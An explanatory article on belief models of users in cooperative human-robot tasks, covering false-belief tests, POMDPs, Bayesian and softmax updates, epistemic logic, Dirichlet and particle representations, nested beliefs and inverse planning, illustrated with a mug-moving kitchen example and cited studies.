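# Tracking what a person believes: belief models of users in cooperative tasks

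## What it means to model a person's beliefs

A belief model of a user is the part of a machine that tracks what the person working with it thinks is true about the world. A household robot or a driving assistant may have excellent information and still help badly, because the person acts on their own information, which can be out of date or wrong. Work on this problem draws on the older fields of developmental psychology, which studies how children come to understand that other people can be mistaken, and planning under uncertainty, which provides a way to represent such mistakes as numbers and compute with them. The ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to someone else and predict their behaviour from them is called theory of mind.

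### The false-belief test

The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the standard test of this ability in 1983. As Wellman, Cross and Watson retell it in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (2001), a boy named Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes off to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. Maxi comes back, and the experimenter asks the child being tested where Maxi will look for the chocolate.

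The correct answer is the cupboard, although the chocolate is no longer there. In the original study, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both of two such stories, compared with 57% of four- to six-year-olds and 86% of six- to nine-year-olds, according to the abstract on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page. Forgetting explains few of the errors, since four- to six-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten the object's first location in only about a fifth of cases.

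Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies and found that preschoolers start below chance and rise above it as they get older, across countries and many versions of the task. A child who guessed between two places would be right half the time. Younger children do worse than that because they name the drawer, where they themselves know the chocolate is. A robot that predicts people from its own map of the kitchen makes the same error, and a more accurate map won't fix it. Predicting what Maxi will do requires knowing what he believes, and the facts about the chocolate matter only to the extent that he has learned them.

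People's beliefs affect what they say as well as where they look. Wimmer and Perner then told the children that the character wanted either to deceive a rival about the object's location or to inform a friend. A character who is wrong about the location will send the friend to the empty place and accidentally send the rival to the right one. Children who had answered the first question correctly predicted this correctly 85% of the time.

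Psychologists still disagree about what passing or failing the false-belief task shows. Baratgin, Dubois-Sage and colleagues (2020), in *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task*, suspect that three-year-olds take the adult's question as a teacher's check that they know where the chocolate is. They gave the unchanged story to 62 three-year-olds, with either a human or a small humanoid robot asking the question. The experimenters introduced the robot as ignorant and slow, and the children did significantly better with it. A team led by William Fabricius doubts that passing shows an understanding of false beliefs. Neuroscience News' *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs* reports that when the team added a third box that never held the chocolate, young children split evenly between that box and the one where Maxi had left the chocolate. These children seem to reason that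 Maxi does not know where the chocolate is and will therefore look in the wrong place, which is enough to give the correct answer when there are only two boxes.

Neither dispute affects the logic of the test, but the third box shows that to predict which mistake a person will make, a machine needs to represent what they believe. Marking the person as "uninformed" only lets it predict that they will make some mistake.

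### A mug changes cupboards

A robot in a kitchen provides a numerical example of the same situation. While a person is out of the room, the robot moves their mug from cupboard B to cupboard A. The person then returns to fetch it, and the robot does not know whether they noticed the move, perhaps through the open door. It considers three possible values for the probability the person assigns to the mug being in A, which are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.1, the person saw nothing and expects the mug to still be in B. At 0.5, they saw the robot holding the mug but lost sight of where it went. At 0.9, they saw nearly the whole move. The robot initially treats the three possibilities as equally likely.

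The human belief and the belief estimate both involve probabilities and are easy to confuse. The human belief is the set of probabilities that the person assigns to the possible states of the world, such as 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. It is false if it assigns high probability to something untrue, as in this example, where B is untrue. The belief estimate is the machine's uncertain estimate of the human belief. In the kitchen example, it assigns a probability of one third to each of the three candidate beliefs. The robot knows where the mug is because it moved the mug itself, so it is uncertain only about what the person believes.

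Averaging the three candidates gives 0.5, but this average doesn't show whether the robot is sure the person is torn between the cupboards, or thinks the person is probably confident but can't tell which cupboard they favor. These two cases pose different problems for the robot.

The belief estimate is one part of a user model, which is a system's internal description of the person it works with. *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots* (Breazeal, Gray and Berlin, 2009) describes an early version built into a humanoid robot called Leonardo. The software worked out what the human partner could see from where they stood, then applied the routine that built the robot's own beliefs to that viewpoint to estimate the partner's beliefs. Because both sets of beliefs had the same format, the software could compare them and find where they differed.

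Most user models in everyday products represent something other than the user's beliefs. The definitions of a "user profile" collected in *User Modeling and User Profiling* (Purificato, Boratto and De Luca, 2024) cover interests, habits, preferences and demographic details. *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* (Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues, 2019) divides user models into four levels. The first is a fixed description that never adapts, and the second includes the learned profiles behind recommendation systems. Belief models start at the third level, where the system treats the user as someone who plans using beliefs about the world. At the fourth, those beliefs include beliefs about the adaptive system itself.

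Gena (2026), in *Mind Modeling*, gives an example of what a profile misses. An elderly person hesitates during a robot's daily check-in and does not mention their medication. This might be recorded in a profile as poor adherence. Gena's proposed framework, not yet tested empirically, keeps several explanations open: the person believes they have already taken the pills, has forgotten them, or is avoiding the subject. Each calls for a different reply. Unlike a taste, a belief can be false, so it makes sense to correct it. It may also change as soon as the person glances into a cupboard.

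### Belief, goal and preference

A goal is what the person is trying to bring about, and a preference is how much they value one outcome over another. Both are distinct from belief, but an observer sees only the action that all three produce together. If the person in the kitchen opens cupboard B, they may think the mug is there, or they may know it is not and want a plate.

An experiment with infants turns on exactly this ambiguity. Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009), in *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm*, had an adult put a toy in a box, after which an experimenter moved it to a second box. The adult either watched the move or was out of the room. He then tugged at the first box, now empty, and failed to open it. If he had missed the move, he presumably wanted the toy, and the useful response was to go to the second box; 72%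 of the eighteen-month-olds did so. If he had watched, he had to want the first box open for some other reason, and 84% went to that one. The tug was the same in both cases, but the adult's belief changed what it meant and therefore what counted as help. (The figures cover 50 infants who helped without a parent's assistance; a further 18 did not help at all.)

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes how people infer what others believe and want from their actions. A person's perceptions combine with their earlier beliefs to form their present beliefs, which together with their desires produce their actions. Inverse planning works backwards from the observed actions to the beliefs or goals that would make them sensible. For comparison, the paper includes a model in which the actor always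 sees the true state of the world. This model could not reproduce people's judgements about others because it cannot represent a belief that differs from the facts.

### The formal pieces

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a model of acting when the state of the world shows itself only through incomplete observations. In the standard definition that Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra give in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998), it consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which actions change the state, a reward for each action in each state, and a set of observations. The person never receives the state itself. They receive an observation whose probability depends on the state, in the simplest form

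p(observation | state).

In the kitchen, the two states that matter are the mug being in cupboard A and the mug being in cupboard B. A glimpse of the robot's arm near cupboard A is an observation that is more probable if the mug is now in A than if it is still in B.

Bayes' rule turns observations into belief:

new belief in a state ∝ p(observation | state) × old belief in that state.

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so after multiplying, we rescale the results to add up to 1. If the state may have changed since the old belief was formed, we adjust that belief for the probabilities of those changes before multiplying.

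Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a corridor of four squares with a goal on the third. The robot knows it is on one of the other three squares, which look identical, and gives each a probability of one third. It tries to move east. A move succeeds nine times in ten; otherwise the robot slips west, and at either end of the corridor a blocked move leaves it in place. After the move, the goal square has a third of the probability. But the robot sees no goal, so that share drops to zero and the rest scales up, leaving 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 on squares one, two and four. After a second move east, again with no goal in sight, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot has learned a good deal from not seeing the goal. Yet it could have been on square one the whole time, in which case its belief would be badly wrong even though it was computed correctly. A person can also hold a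 false belief without reasoning badly, like the one who walks back into the kitchen expecting the mug in B.

The last piece links belief to action. Under softmax choice, a person usually, but not always, picks the action that looks best given their belief:

p(action | belief) ∝ exp(tau × value of the action under that belief).

The value is the reward that the person can expect if their belief is right, and tau sets how reliably they go for the better option. Suppose that opening the right cupboard first is worth 1 and opening the wrong one 0. To someone who gives A a probability of 0.1, opening A is then worth 0.1 and opening B 0.9. The formula yields these chances that the person tries A first:

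| Human belief that the mug is in A | tau = 1 | tau = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 69% | 98% |

At tau = 0 the person is equally likely to choose any option, whatever they believe. Tau has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling tau.

With tau at 5, the person who missed the move walks to the wrong cupboard 98 times in 100. An observer who judges this by the facts would call it careless, but the choice is sensible given what the person believes. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) gives the example of someone looking for a misplaced phone in one unlikely spot after another. The search looks irrational until one allows for a faulty memory of where the phone was last. An assistant that tracks the person's belief can offer the missing fact, but it wouldn't know what to say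 if it attributed the search to irrationality.

### What cooperation adds

Softmax choice and Bayes' rule would work just as well for predicting a stranger or an opponent, but cooperation changes what the machine can do with the prediction. In *Theory of Mind based Communication for Human Agent Cooperation*, Buehler and Weisswange (2020) describe cooperation as two nested POMDPs. The person acts under uncertainty about the world. The machine observes the world and what the person perceives and does, but is uncertain about what the person believes.

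The machine can also change the belief it is estimating. A message gives the person another observation, which updates their belief by Bayes' rule and may change their next action. If someone thinks the probability that the mug is in A is 0.1, the message "The mug is in A" would raise it to nearly 1, provided they trust the robot.

In a cooperative task, the machine is designed to pursue the result the person wants. In poker, by contrast, a player can benefit from an opponent's false belief and may work to create one. Buehler and Weisswange's machine maximises the person's own reward minus a penalty for each message, which represents distraction and delay. It therefore gains nothing from misleading the person, and it has a reason to keep quiet when a mistake is harmless. For example, if the person has come back for a plate, the machine can leave their false belief about the mug uncorrected.

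*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) is sceptical of the whole vocabulary of mental models and theory of mind. It argues that how a system changes what people do in joint work matters more than whether it passes a false-belief test, and that good collaboration requires mutual adaptation rather than machines with a theory of mind. The point about testing is fair, because a belief estimate is useless if it never changes the help a system gives. But the robot in the kitchen still has to decide whether to speak, and it cannot do that well without some record of what the person has seen, whatever that record is called.

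A harder problem is that the machine may be the one that is wrong. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm whose cameras sometimes miss things. A user might ask why the robot cannot grasp the greenish cup in front of them, when the reason is that the cup is missing from the robot's model of the scene. The system explains what the model contains and then lets the user overrule it. If the robot's model has a drawer as open and the user says it is closed, the system can update the model. The mug example leaves this problem out by assuming that the robot correctly remembers where it put the mug.

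## Representing a belief and updating it from what the person sees and hears

In the kitchen example, the person's belief was a single number, the probability that the mug was in cupboard A. A real kitchen holds dozens of objects, and the person may be right about some, wrong about others and unsure about the rest. The format of the belief estimate determines which of these cases a machine can distinguish and how much computation each update takes.

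### A list of facts for each person

The simplest format is a separate list of facts for each person. The robot's own list might have the mug in A while the person's list has it in B, with the kettle on the stove in both. The robot updates the person's list only when the person could have seen the change. Leonardo, a robot Breazeal and colleagues built, kept records of this kind and could compare them to find false beliefs.

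Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs*, built such records from video. Four cameras filmed three people moving a dozen or more similar cups, and the researchers asked the system 200 questions about where a given person thought a given cup was. It answered 81% correctly, compared with 39% for picking at random among cups that looked the same. In a separate test, it located the cups correctly 88% of the time, so errors in tracking the cups probably caused some of the errors about beliefs.

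A fact list cannot express doubt. Kolb and Feigh (2024), in *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, argue that it suits settings where the robot sees everything and the person seldom misreads what they see. In their cooking game, a player put a plate down on a counter outside the robot's view, and the robot's list still had the plate in the player's hand. Because the robot derived the player's list from its own, it attributed the same mistake to the player, who knew where the plate was.

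### Possible worlds

Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, replaces the list with a set of possible worlds, each a complete description of the facts. Each person has arrows from every world to the worlds they would consider possible if that world were the actual one. The person believes a statement if it is true in all the worlds their arrows lead to. A person is unsure where the mug is if their arrows lead to one world with the mug in A and another with the mug in B. Following Anne's arrows and then Sally's shows what Anne thinks Sally thinks, and longer chains of arrows represent deeper levels of nesting.

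Dissing and Bolander (2020), in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, programmed a humanoid robot called Pepper to track what people believe about where objects are. Two people moved coloured cubes between numbered boxes and walked in and out of the room, while the robot followed the cubes and recorded who could see whom. The software represents a person's beliefs as arrows to the worlds that person considers possible. Whenever someone moves a cube, it makes two copies of the current worlds and applies the move to only one. People who are watching get arrows within the changed copy, while anyone outside gets arrows to the unchanged copy and so still believes the cube is where it was.

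The robot identified the false belief in all 25 runs, which involved 50 people who had never encountered it before, although in most runs someone had to repeat an action that the cameras had missed. It also passed a harder test with three people. Two of them knew that the cube was in box 2, but each wrongly thought that the other believed it was in box 1.

The format has no degrees, however. A person who saw nearly the whole move and a person who barely caught a glimpse of it may have exactly the same set of possible worlds. It also cannot model someone recovering from a false belief. Suppose the only world that a person considers possible has the mug in B. They open B and find it empty, which rules out that world and leaves them with none. Dissing and Bolander acknowledge the problem and suggest a richer logic that ranks worlds by plausibility. This is a serious gap for an assistant whose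 main use is to correct false beliefs. (Bayes' rule has a version of the same problem, because a state with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Designers avoid it by never going all the way to zero.)

### Probabilities, whole and in pieces

Giving each state a probability lets the model represent degrees of belief again, but the number of states grows quickly. In *Theory of Mind Based Assistive Communication in Complex Human Robot Cooperation* (Buehler, Adamy and Weisswange, 2021), a person and a robot arm make sushi together to fill customers' orders. The person could be wrong about what was at any of 10 locations, such as the cutting board or the robot's hand, each with between 4 and 37 possible contents. They could also misremember any of 6 recipes. Every combination is a separate state, which gives about 8.4 × 10^16 states. At eight bytes per probability,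 storing a single human belief would take about 670 petabytes, and an estimate of the person's belief has to cover many candidate beliefs.

Buehler and colleagues therefore split the state into 16 aspects, one for each location and each recipe, and gave each aspect its own distribution. 271 numbers are then enough, because the counts of possibilities for each aspect are added rather than multiplied.

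The drawback of splitting a belief into aspects is that the aspects are treated as independent. Suppose a robot splits the mug problem by cupboard, so that "mug in A" and "mug in B" are two aspects, and the person gives each a probability of 0.5. Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.25 that the mug is in both cupboards and 0.25 that it is in neither. The robot could avoid this error by treating the mug's location as one aspect, but then it no longer tracks facts about the cupboards, such as one being too small for two mugs.

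A distribution for each aspect describes the human belief. The machine also needs to express its own uncertainty about that belief, and for this Buehler and colleagues use a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions. For an aspect with k possible contents, it has k positive parameters α₁ to αₖ, and

density of belief b ∝ b₁^(α₁ − 1) × … × bₖ^(αₖ − 1).

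On average, the person gives content i the probability αᵢ divided by the sum of all the parameters. The larger the sum, the more closely the candidate beliefs cluster around that average. For the two cupboards, the Dirichlet parameters (50, 50) and (0.1, 0.1) both give an average of 0.5. With (50, 50), the person is almost certainly torn between A and B, while with (0.1, 0.1) they are almost certainly confident in one of them, but the robot can't tell which.

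To update the estimate, the software draws sample beliefs from the Dirichlet distributions and changes each one as the person's own belief would change. It then picks new parameters that reproduce the average and spread of the samples, which is called moment matching. This loses some detail. In the mug example, the three equally weighted candidates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give two parameters of about 0.67 each. The resulting curve is highest near 0 and 1 and lowest at 0.5, even though 0.5 was one of the candidates.

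Even with the state split, the system was still too slow for live use. Belief inference and message planning together took about 8 seconds per step, while people acted about every 2 seconds, so a human expert triggered the messages in the user study.

Sampled beliefs, or particles, avoid the fixed shape of the Dirichlet. The machine stores a collection of complete candidate beliefs, and the three values in the mug example are three particles. *GOMA* (Ying, Jha and colleagues, 2024) uses particles to decide when a household robot should speak. For each particle, the software samples a possible state of the world from the robot's own belief, samples what the person would see in that state, and updates the particle with that observation. If the robot isn't sure where the plate is, its particles will differ about the plate's location, whereas Kolb and Feigh's fact list passed on a single wrong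 location. A set of particles can represent any pattern of belief, including links between aspects, but the machine needs enough of them. If the person thinks the mug is in the dishwasher and no particle has it there, the machine cannot consider that possibility.

Other systems write the belief out as text for a language model, or hold it as a vector of features.

### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

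The person also has some idea of what the robot believes, and the robot can try to estimate that as well. The interactive POMDP, which *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) sets out, extends the ordinary POMDP by including models of the other agent in the state. It builds the models up in levels:

- **Level 0** is a belief about the physical world only. A level-0 person thinks the mug is in B and treats the robot's movements as noise in the environment.
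- **Level 1** adds beliefs about the other agent's level-0 model. The robot thinks the mug is in A and that the person thinks it is in B.
- **Level 2** adds beliefs about the other agent's level-1 model. The robot estimates what the person thinks the robot believes, for example that the robot also expects the mug to be in B.

In symbols, the states that an agent considers at level l are

S × M(l − 1),

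where S is the set of physical states and M(l − 1) is the set of possible models of the other agent up to the level below. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) compares these nested beliefs to the hierarchical priors of Bayesian statistics, in which the parameters of one distribution have a distribution of their own.

With M candidate models at every level of nesting, solving a level-l problem requires solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. Ten candidates mean about 10 POMDPs at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. Unlimited nesting is not computable. Ying and colleagues stop at a depth of two and cite evidence that people rarely reason further. Gurney and Marsella (2026) give another reason to stop early in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, a formal account of how people infer each other's beliefs. Each nested agent inherits only the part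 of the history that was visible to it, so deeper levels tend to rest on less and less information. Dissing and Bolander's robot has no depth limit, but it stores only the possible worlds, without their probabilities. After the ten actions of its three-person test, its whole model consisted of four worlds.

Level 1 is usually enough for fetching mugs, but it can't represent what the person expects the robot to report. A person who expects the robot to report every change will take its silence as a sign that nothing has moved, so a robot that stops at level 1 will underestimate how misleading its silence is.

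### Two filters

In the simplest update from what a person sees, the machine filters the world through its own view and then filters the result through the person's view. Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, built a household system on this principle in April 2026. It represents a belief as a map of objects, each with a type and one location, and it works as follows:

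1. The robot starts with a map of the house and uses a copy of it as its first estimate of the person's belief.
2. As the robot's camera detects objects, the software matches them to remembered objects of the same type and updates their locations on the robot's map.
3. When the person is in view, the software works out where they are and which way their hips and shoulders face, because head direction is unreliable across a room. If the robot lost sight of them for a while, it fills in a plausible path.
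4. The software picks out the objects on the robot's map that lay within the person's field of view and discards those behind walls.
5. It updates only these objects on the person's map and leaves every other entry alone.

In the mug example, both maps start with the mug in B. The robot then moves the mug to A and updates its own map. The person is in the next room, where a wall blocks their view, so their map still has the mug in B. This correctly represents what the person believes, and the robot can detect that the two maps differ.

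Then the person comes back and faces the cupboards, learning nothing new because the doors are shut. But the system counts only walls as obstacles, since furniture rarely blocked the view in the researchers' tests. It therefore treats the mug in A as seen and changes the person's map to A, so nothing prompts the robot to speak up as the person reaches for B. Treating doors as obstacles would fix this, but would not help when the person glimpsed the mug in the robot's gripper and then lost sight of it. The map gives every object exactly one location, so it can place the mug in A, in B or in the middle of the kitchen, but it cannot assign a probability such as 0.5 to any of them.

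Kolb and colleagues tested the system in a household simulator, in a scenario they call "Parents are Out!" A simulated person leaves a tidy house and returns to find most of the objects in new places. The person then walks through the rooms for about a minute while the robot follows. The robot's estimates of where the person thought objects were had an average error of about 0.36 metres. Errors reached up to 0.25 metres even in an unchanged house, because the simulator doesn't report exact camera positions. Giving the robot perfect object detection and perfect tracking of the person made no real difference.

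The robot could then compare the two maps and warn the person about objects that mattered for their next activity, such as cooking. A language model chose which objects to mention. With the prompt that produced the fewest false alarms, 77% of the objects it chose were relevant, but it chose only 41% of all the relevant objects.

The low error is weak evidence about real people, because the simulated person notices everything in view and matches objects to memories by the same procedure as the robot. The test therefore mostly measures how well the robot works out what the person can see. Kolb and Feigh's earlier cooking game used real players and paused every 30 seconds to ask them two multiple-choice questions about the kitchen. The system's estimates agreed moderately with the players' answers. Kolb and Feigh had expected the estimates to be much less accurate when the robot's view was narrower,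 but narrowing the view did not reduce their accuracy much.

A location is something a person can check at a glance, which isn't true of every fact. Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022), in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks*, give the example of a robot that stirs sugar into a cup of coffee and pushes the cup forward while the person is looking away. When the person looks back, they can see that the cup has moved, but they can't see the sugar. Favier and colleagues therefore label each fact as either observable, which a person learns by being in the right place, or inferable, which they learn only by watching the action or hearing about it. (People also learn from actions of their own.)

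Across two simulated tasks, with 512 starting situations each, a planner that uses these labels produced a workable plan every time. An older version, in which everyone instantly knows the effects of every action, did so 22% of the time. About 62% of the new planner's plans included a message, so in the rest the person could find out everything necessary by looking around. These success rates assume that people notice things according to the planner's own rules.

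### What a message changes

A message from the robot changes what the person believes, while a message from the person, such as "I'll get my mug from B", reveals a belief they already have.

Most of these systems handle a message to the person by overwriting the matching entry in the belief model. Ying and colleagues set that part of the person's modeled belief to the robot's own, and Favier and colleagues do the same with single facts. This assumes that the person hears, understands and fully trusts every message. Some participants in the sushi study had trouble understanding certain signals, so the assumption can fail even in a laboratory with willing volunteers.

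Westby and Riedl (2022), in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, treat messages as graded evidence and test this on conversations between people. They used a hidden-profile task, in which a team can find the answer only by pooling clues held by different members. 145 people in 29 teams of five investigated a fictional art theft. For each question, such as who the culprit was, everyone received one shared clue and one private clue. The teams then had five minutes to chat, and each person could write only to certain teammates.

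The researchers afterwards paired each person with a software agent that received the same clues and messages. The agent kept one set of probabilities over the five suspects for its own person and another for each teammate that person was in contact with. Human coders labelled each message as a strong no, maybe no, maybe yes or strong yes about a suspect, and each label had a weight w. When someone wrote a message, the agent updated its estimate of that writer's belief:

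new belief ∝ old belief × w^(−log old belief).

The exponent makes a message count for more when it is surprising. Suppose an agent gives each of the five suspects 20%, and a teammate writes that it might be number 4. With w = 1.45, the weight that best fitted the data for "maybe yes", the estimate for number 4 rises to 31%. If the estimate had been 80%, the same message would raise it only to 81%. Ordinary Bayesian updating, with w as the likelihood, would give 27% and 85% in the two cases.

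To predict its person's final answer, the agent combined that person's probabilities with those of the teammates. Westby and Riedl compared several versions:

| What the agent used | Named the right culprit | Gave the same answer as its person |
|---|---|---|
| Starting clues only | 49% | 47% |
| Clues and the person's own messages | 64% | 73% |
| Clues and teammates' messages | 77% | 66% |
| All of these, with weights that best fit people's answers | 73% | 75% |
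| All of these, with weights chosen for agreement | 72% | 80% |

The people themselves were right 66% of the time. Teammates' messages predicted the culprit better than a person's own messages did, but the person's own messages were better for predicting what that person would answer. In the version that agreed with people most often, a teammate's probabilities counted less than half as much as the person's own. People make too little use of what others tell them, so a tracker built on the assumption that they absorb every message will overestimate what they know. The weights were fitted to the same teams that the table describes, although five adjustable numbers leave little room for overfitting.

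A simulation suggested that the agents could also have helped. Each agent sent each teammate the one message that would bring its estimate of that teammate's belief closest to its own belief. The share of agents that identified the right culprit rose from 77% to 82%, compared with 79% when the message was random. No agent took part in a live conversation, and a live system would need software to do the labelling that people did by hand.

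The agents updated their estimate of a teammate only when that teammate wrote something, so they could not distinguish someone who read a decisive clue and said nothing from someone who never received it. To tell them apart, a tracker has to record what each person has been exposed to, which is the central idea in Gurney and Marsella's account. They argue that inferring a person's belief means reconstructing their information-access history, that is, what they encountered, in what order, from whom, and how credible it was.

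The main example is a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Sam can't see inside. A friend she trusts tells her that the bag contains popcorn and that she should ignore the label, and then she reads the label. A tracker that lets the latest information overwrite the rest would infer that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate, while one that weighs the sources would infer popcorn. Keeping the history is also useful later. If Sam finds out that her friend was joking, her belief should change to chocolate, but a tracker that stored only "popcorn" has no record of why she believed it.

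### Looking, forgetting and finding nothing

People often look at things without noticing them. Kolb and colleagues call it a weakness to treat seeing as all-or-nothing, and suggest a confidence value that depends on viewing angle or time in view. More precise gaze data doesn't remove the problem. Buehler and colleagues gave participants eye-tracking glasses and counted every gaze sample as a new observation. If each sample doubles the odds of the truth, ten samples raise the modeled belief in it from 0.1 to 0.99. Most eye trackers record ten samples in a fraction of a second, even when the person is staring into space.

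The machine can instead assign a probability to noticing. Suppose the mug is now on an open shelf, still labelled A, and there is a 70% chance that the person noticed it as they walked past. The belief estimate should then put 70% on a belief near 1 and 30% on the old belief of 0.1. The machine should keep these two beliefs separate, because averaging them to 0.73 understates the chance that the person goes to B first. With tau at 5, the average gives a 9% chance and the two-part estimate gives 30%, so a robot that used the average would stay silent too often.

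These systems rarely model forgetting. Yuan and colleagues assume that a belief persists until the person gets contrary information, and Kolb and colleagues keep old entries indefinitely. One remedy is to let beliefs fade. If a belief keeps 90% of its strength each hour and the other 10% is split evenly between the two cupboards, a probability of 0.9 falls to about 0.64 after ten hours. The right rate is unknown because, as Kolb and colleagues note, nobody has yet collected data on what people know about their surroundings in a realistic home or workplace.

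People can also change their beliefs about things they haven't looked at. A parent who comes home to a wrecked living room will stop expecting a tidy kitchen, but the simulated parent in Kolb and colleagues' test keeps the old map of each room until they walk into that room.

A person also learns from not finding an object, as the robot in Kaelbling and colleagues' corridor did. If the person opens B and the mug isn't there, they learn that it is somewhere else. The two-filter update changes entries only for objects the person sees, so the robot's record of the person's beliefs would still place the mug in B. Favier and colleagues report the same failure when a person standing in the kitchen wrongly believes the pasta is there. Their planner works around it by telling the person where the pasta is.

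Probabilities are easy to update when the person finds the cupboard empty. If the person gave B a probability of 0.9 and would overlook a mug that was there one time in twenty, looking into B without seeing the mug lowers its probability to 0.31 and raises that of A to 0.69. This works only if the belief is about where the mug is. In a format that stores a separate belief for each location, like the one in the sushi task, seeing an empty cutting board changes only the belief about the cutting board.

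A person can also have no belief about something. A model might assign 0.5 both to a guest who has never heard of the mug and to a resident who is unsure which cupboard it is in, but only the resident will go and look. Gurney and Marsella's format distinguishes the two because the guest's history contains nothing about a mug. They rate Bayesian models as unable to represent this difference, which seems too strong, since a designer could add an aspect for whether the person knows that the mug exists. Their theory has not yet been tested against data from participants, and it takes the information-access history as given, so it does not model distorted memories. A robot using it would still have to work out what the person took in from the same uncertain evidence about where they were looking.

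## Inferring belief from what the person does

A person's next action is evidence of what they actually noticed, whereas their gaze and position show only what they could have noticed. Someone who walks past the mug on its open shelf and then heads for cupboard B probably didn't notice it. Inverse planning makes this kind of inference by calculation.

### One step toward cupboard B

In the first version of the mug example, the robot moved the mug from B to A while the person was out, and it considers three equally likely values for the probability the person gives to A. The person now takes a step toward B. The robot can use that step as follows:

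1. It lists the candidate beliefs, which are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.
2. It plans under each candidate as the person would. Someone who gives A a probability of p values opening A at p and opening B at 1 − p.
3. It scores the observed action by softmax choice, which gives the probability of a step toward B under each candidate.
4. It multiplies each candidate's weight by this score and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

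In symbols,

new weight of a belief ∝ p(action | belief) × old weight.

This is Bayes' rule again, applied to the person's belief instead of the mug. With tau at 4, the probability of a step toward B is 1 / (1 + exp(4 × (2p − 1))), which gives these results:

| Human belief that the mug is in A | Weight before | Probability of a step toward B | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.961 | 0.641 |
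| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 0.333 | 0.039 | 0.026 |

The robot's average estimate of the person's probability for A falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

The weight on the middle row stays the same, because a person who is torn between the cupboards steps toward B half the time, and the robot had already given a step toward B a probability of one half. The step shifts weight from one confident candidate to the other, but the robot learns nothing about whether the person is torn. To find that out, it would have to watch for other behaviour, such as a pause in the middle of the room.

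The calculation also assumes that both cupboards are equally easy to reach. Suppose A is across the room, and the walk there counts 0.5 against it on the same scale. A step toward B then lowers the estimate only to 0.36, because someone with no idea where the mug is would also try the nearer cupboard first. A step toward A would raise the estimate to 0.84, compared with 0.75 when the distances are equal, because an action is stronger evidence of belief when the person goes out of their way to take it.

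### How much rests on tau

With tau at 0.5, the same step has probabilities of 0.599, 0.5 and 0.401 under the three candidates. Their weights become 0.399, 0.333 and 0.268, and the estimate falls only to 0.45. The robot would need to see about six independent choices like this to learn as much as it does from one at tau = 4.

Setting tau too high can instead make the robot permanently rule out the correct candidate. If the robot assumes that the person always picks the better option, one step brings the estimate to 0.23, which is hardly lower than 0.25, but it also gives the candidate of 0.9 a weight of exactly zero. The robot then can't recover that candidate, even if the person knew where the mug was and reached for B out of habit.

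A robot can't infer the right value of tau from the step alone, because the overall probability of a step toward B is one half at every tau. It could estimate tau by watching the person when it already knows what they believe, for instance when they fetch something they put away a minute ago. The robot also has to decide what counts as a choice. If a person decides once to go to B and takes six steps toward it, a tracker that counts each step as a separate decision will soon be far too certain about what the person believes.

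### Walking past the Korean truck

Baker and colleagues tested inverse planning as an account of how people interpret each other's behavior. In their first experiment, 16 people watched animations of a hungry student, drawn as a triangle, looking for lunch on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. Three trucks might come, one selling Korean food, one Lebanese and one Mexican. In one scenario, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

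Participants inferred that the student liked Mexican food best and had set out believing that the Mexican truck was probably in the far spot. That truck never appears in the animation. A rule that assumes people's goals are the things they walk to could not produce this answer, because the student was walking to a truck that he thought would be there but wasn't.

The experiment had 73 such scenarios, which varied the layout, the trucks present, the starting point and the path. For each, participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had initially believed about the far spot. The researchers' model used a grid of possible beliefs and desires, applied a small penalty to each step, and weighted each combination by how well it explained the path.

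In the second experiment, 176 people recruited online saw only the path. They knew the walker's preferences among three food carts and that his two favourites might be closed, and they had to work out where each cart stood. In one case he looked at the north spot, walked on until he could see the west spot, and returned to the north. Most people concluded that his favourite cart was in the west but closed, and that he had settled for his second choice. A robot could use the same inference to learn about parts of a room that its own cameras can't see.

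The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and the average ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Each model's settings were fitted on some of the scenarios, and the correlation was calculated on the rest.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walker always knows the true state | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
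| Movement cues only, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

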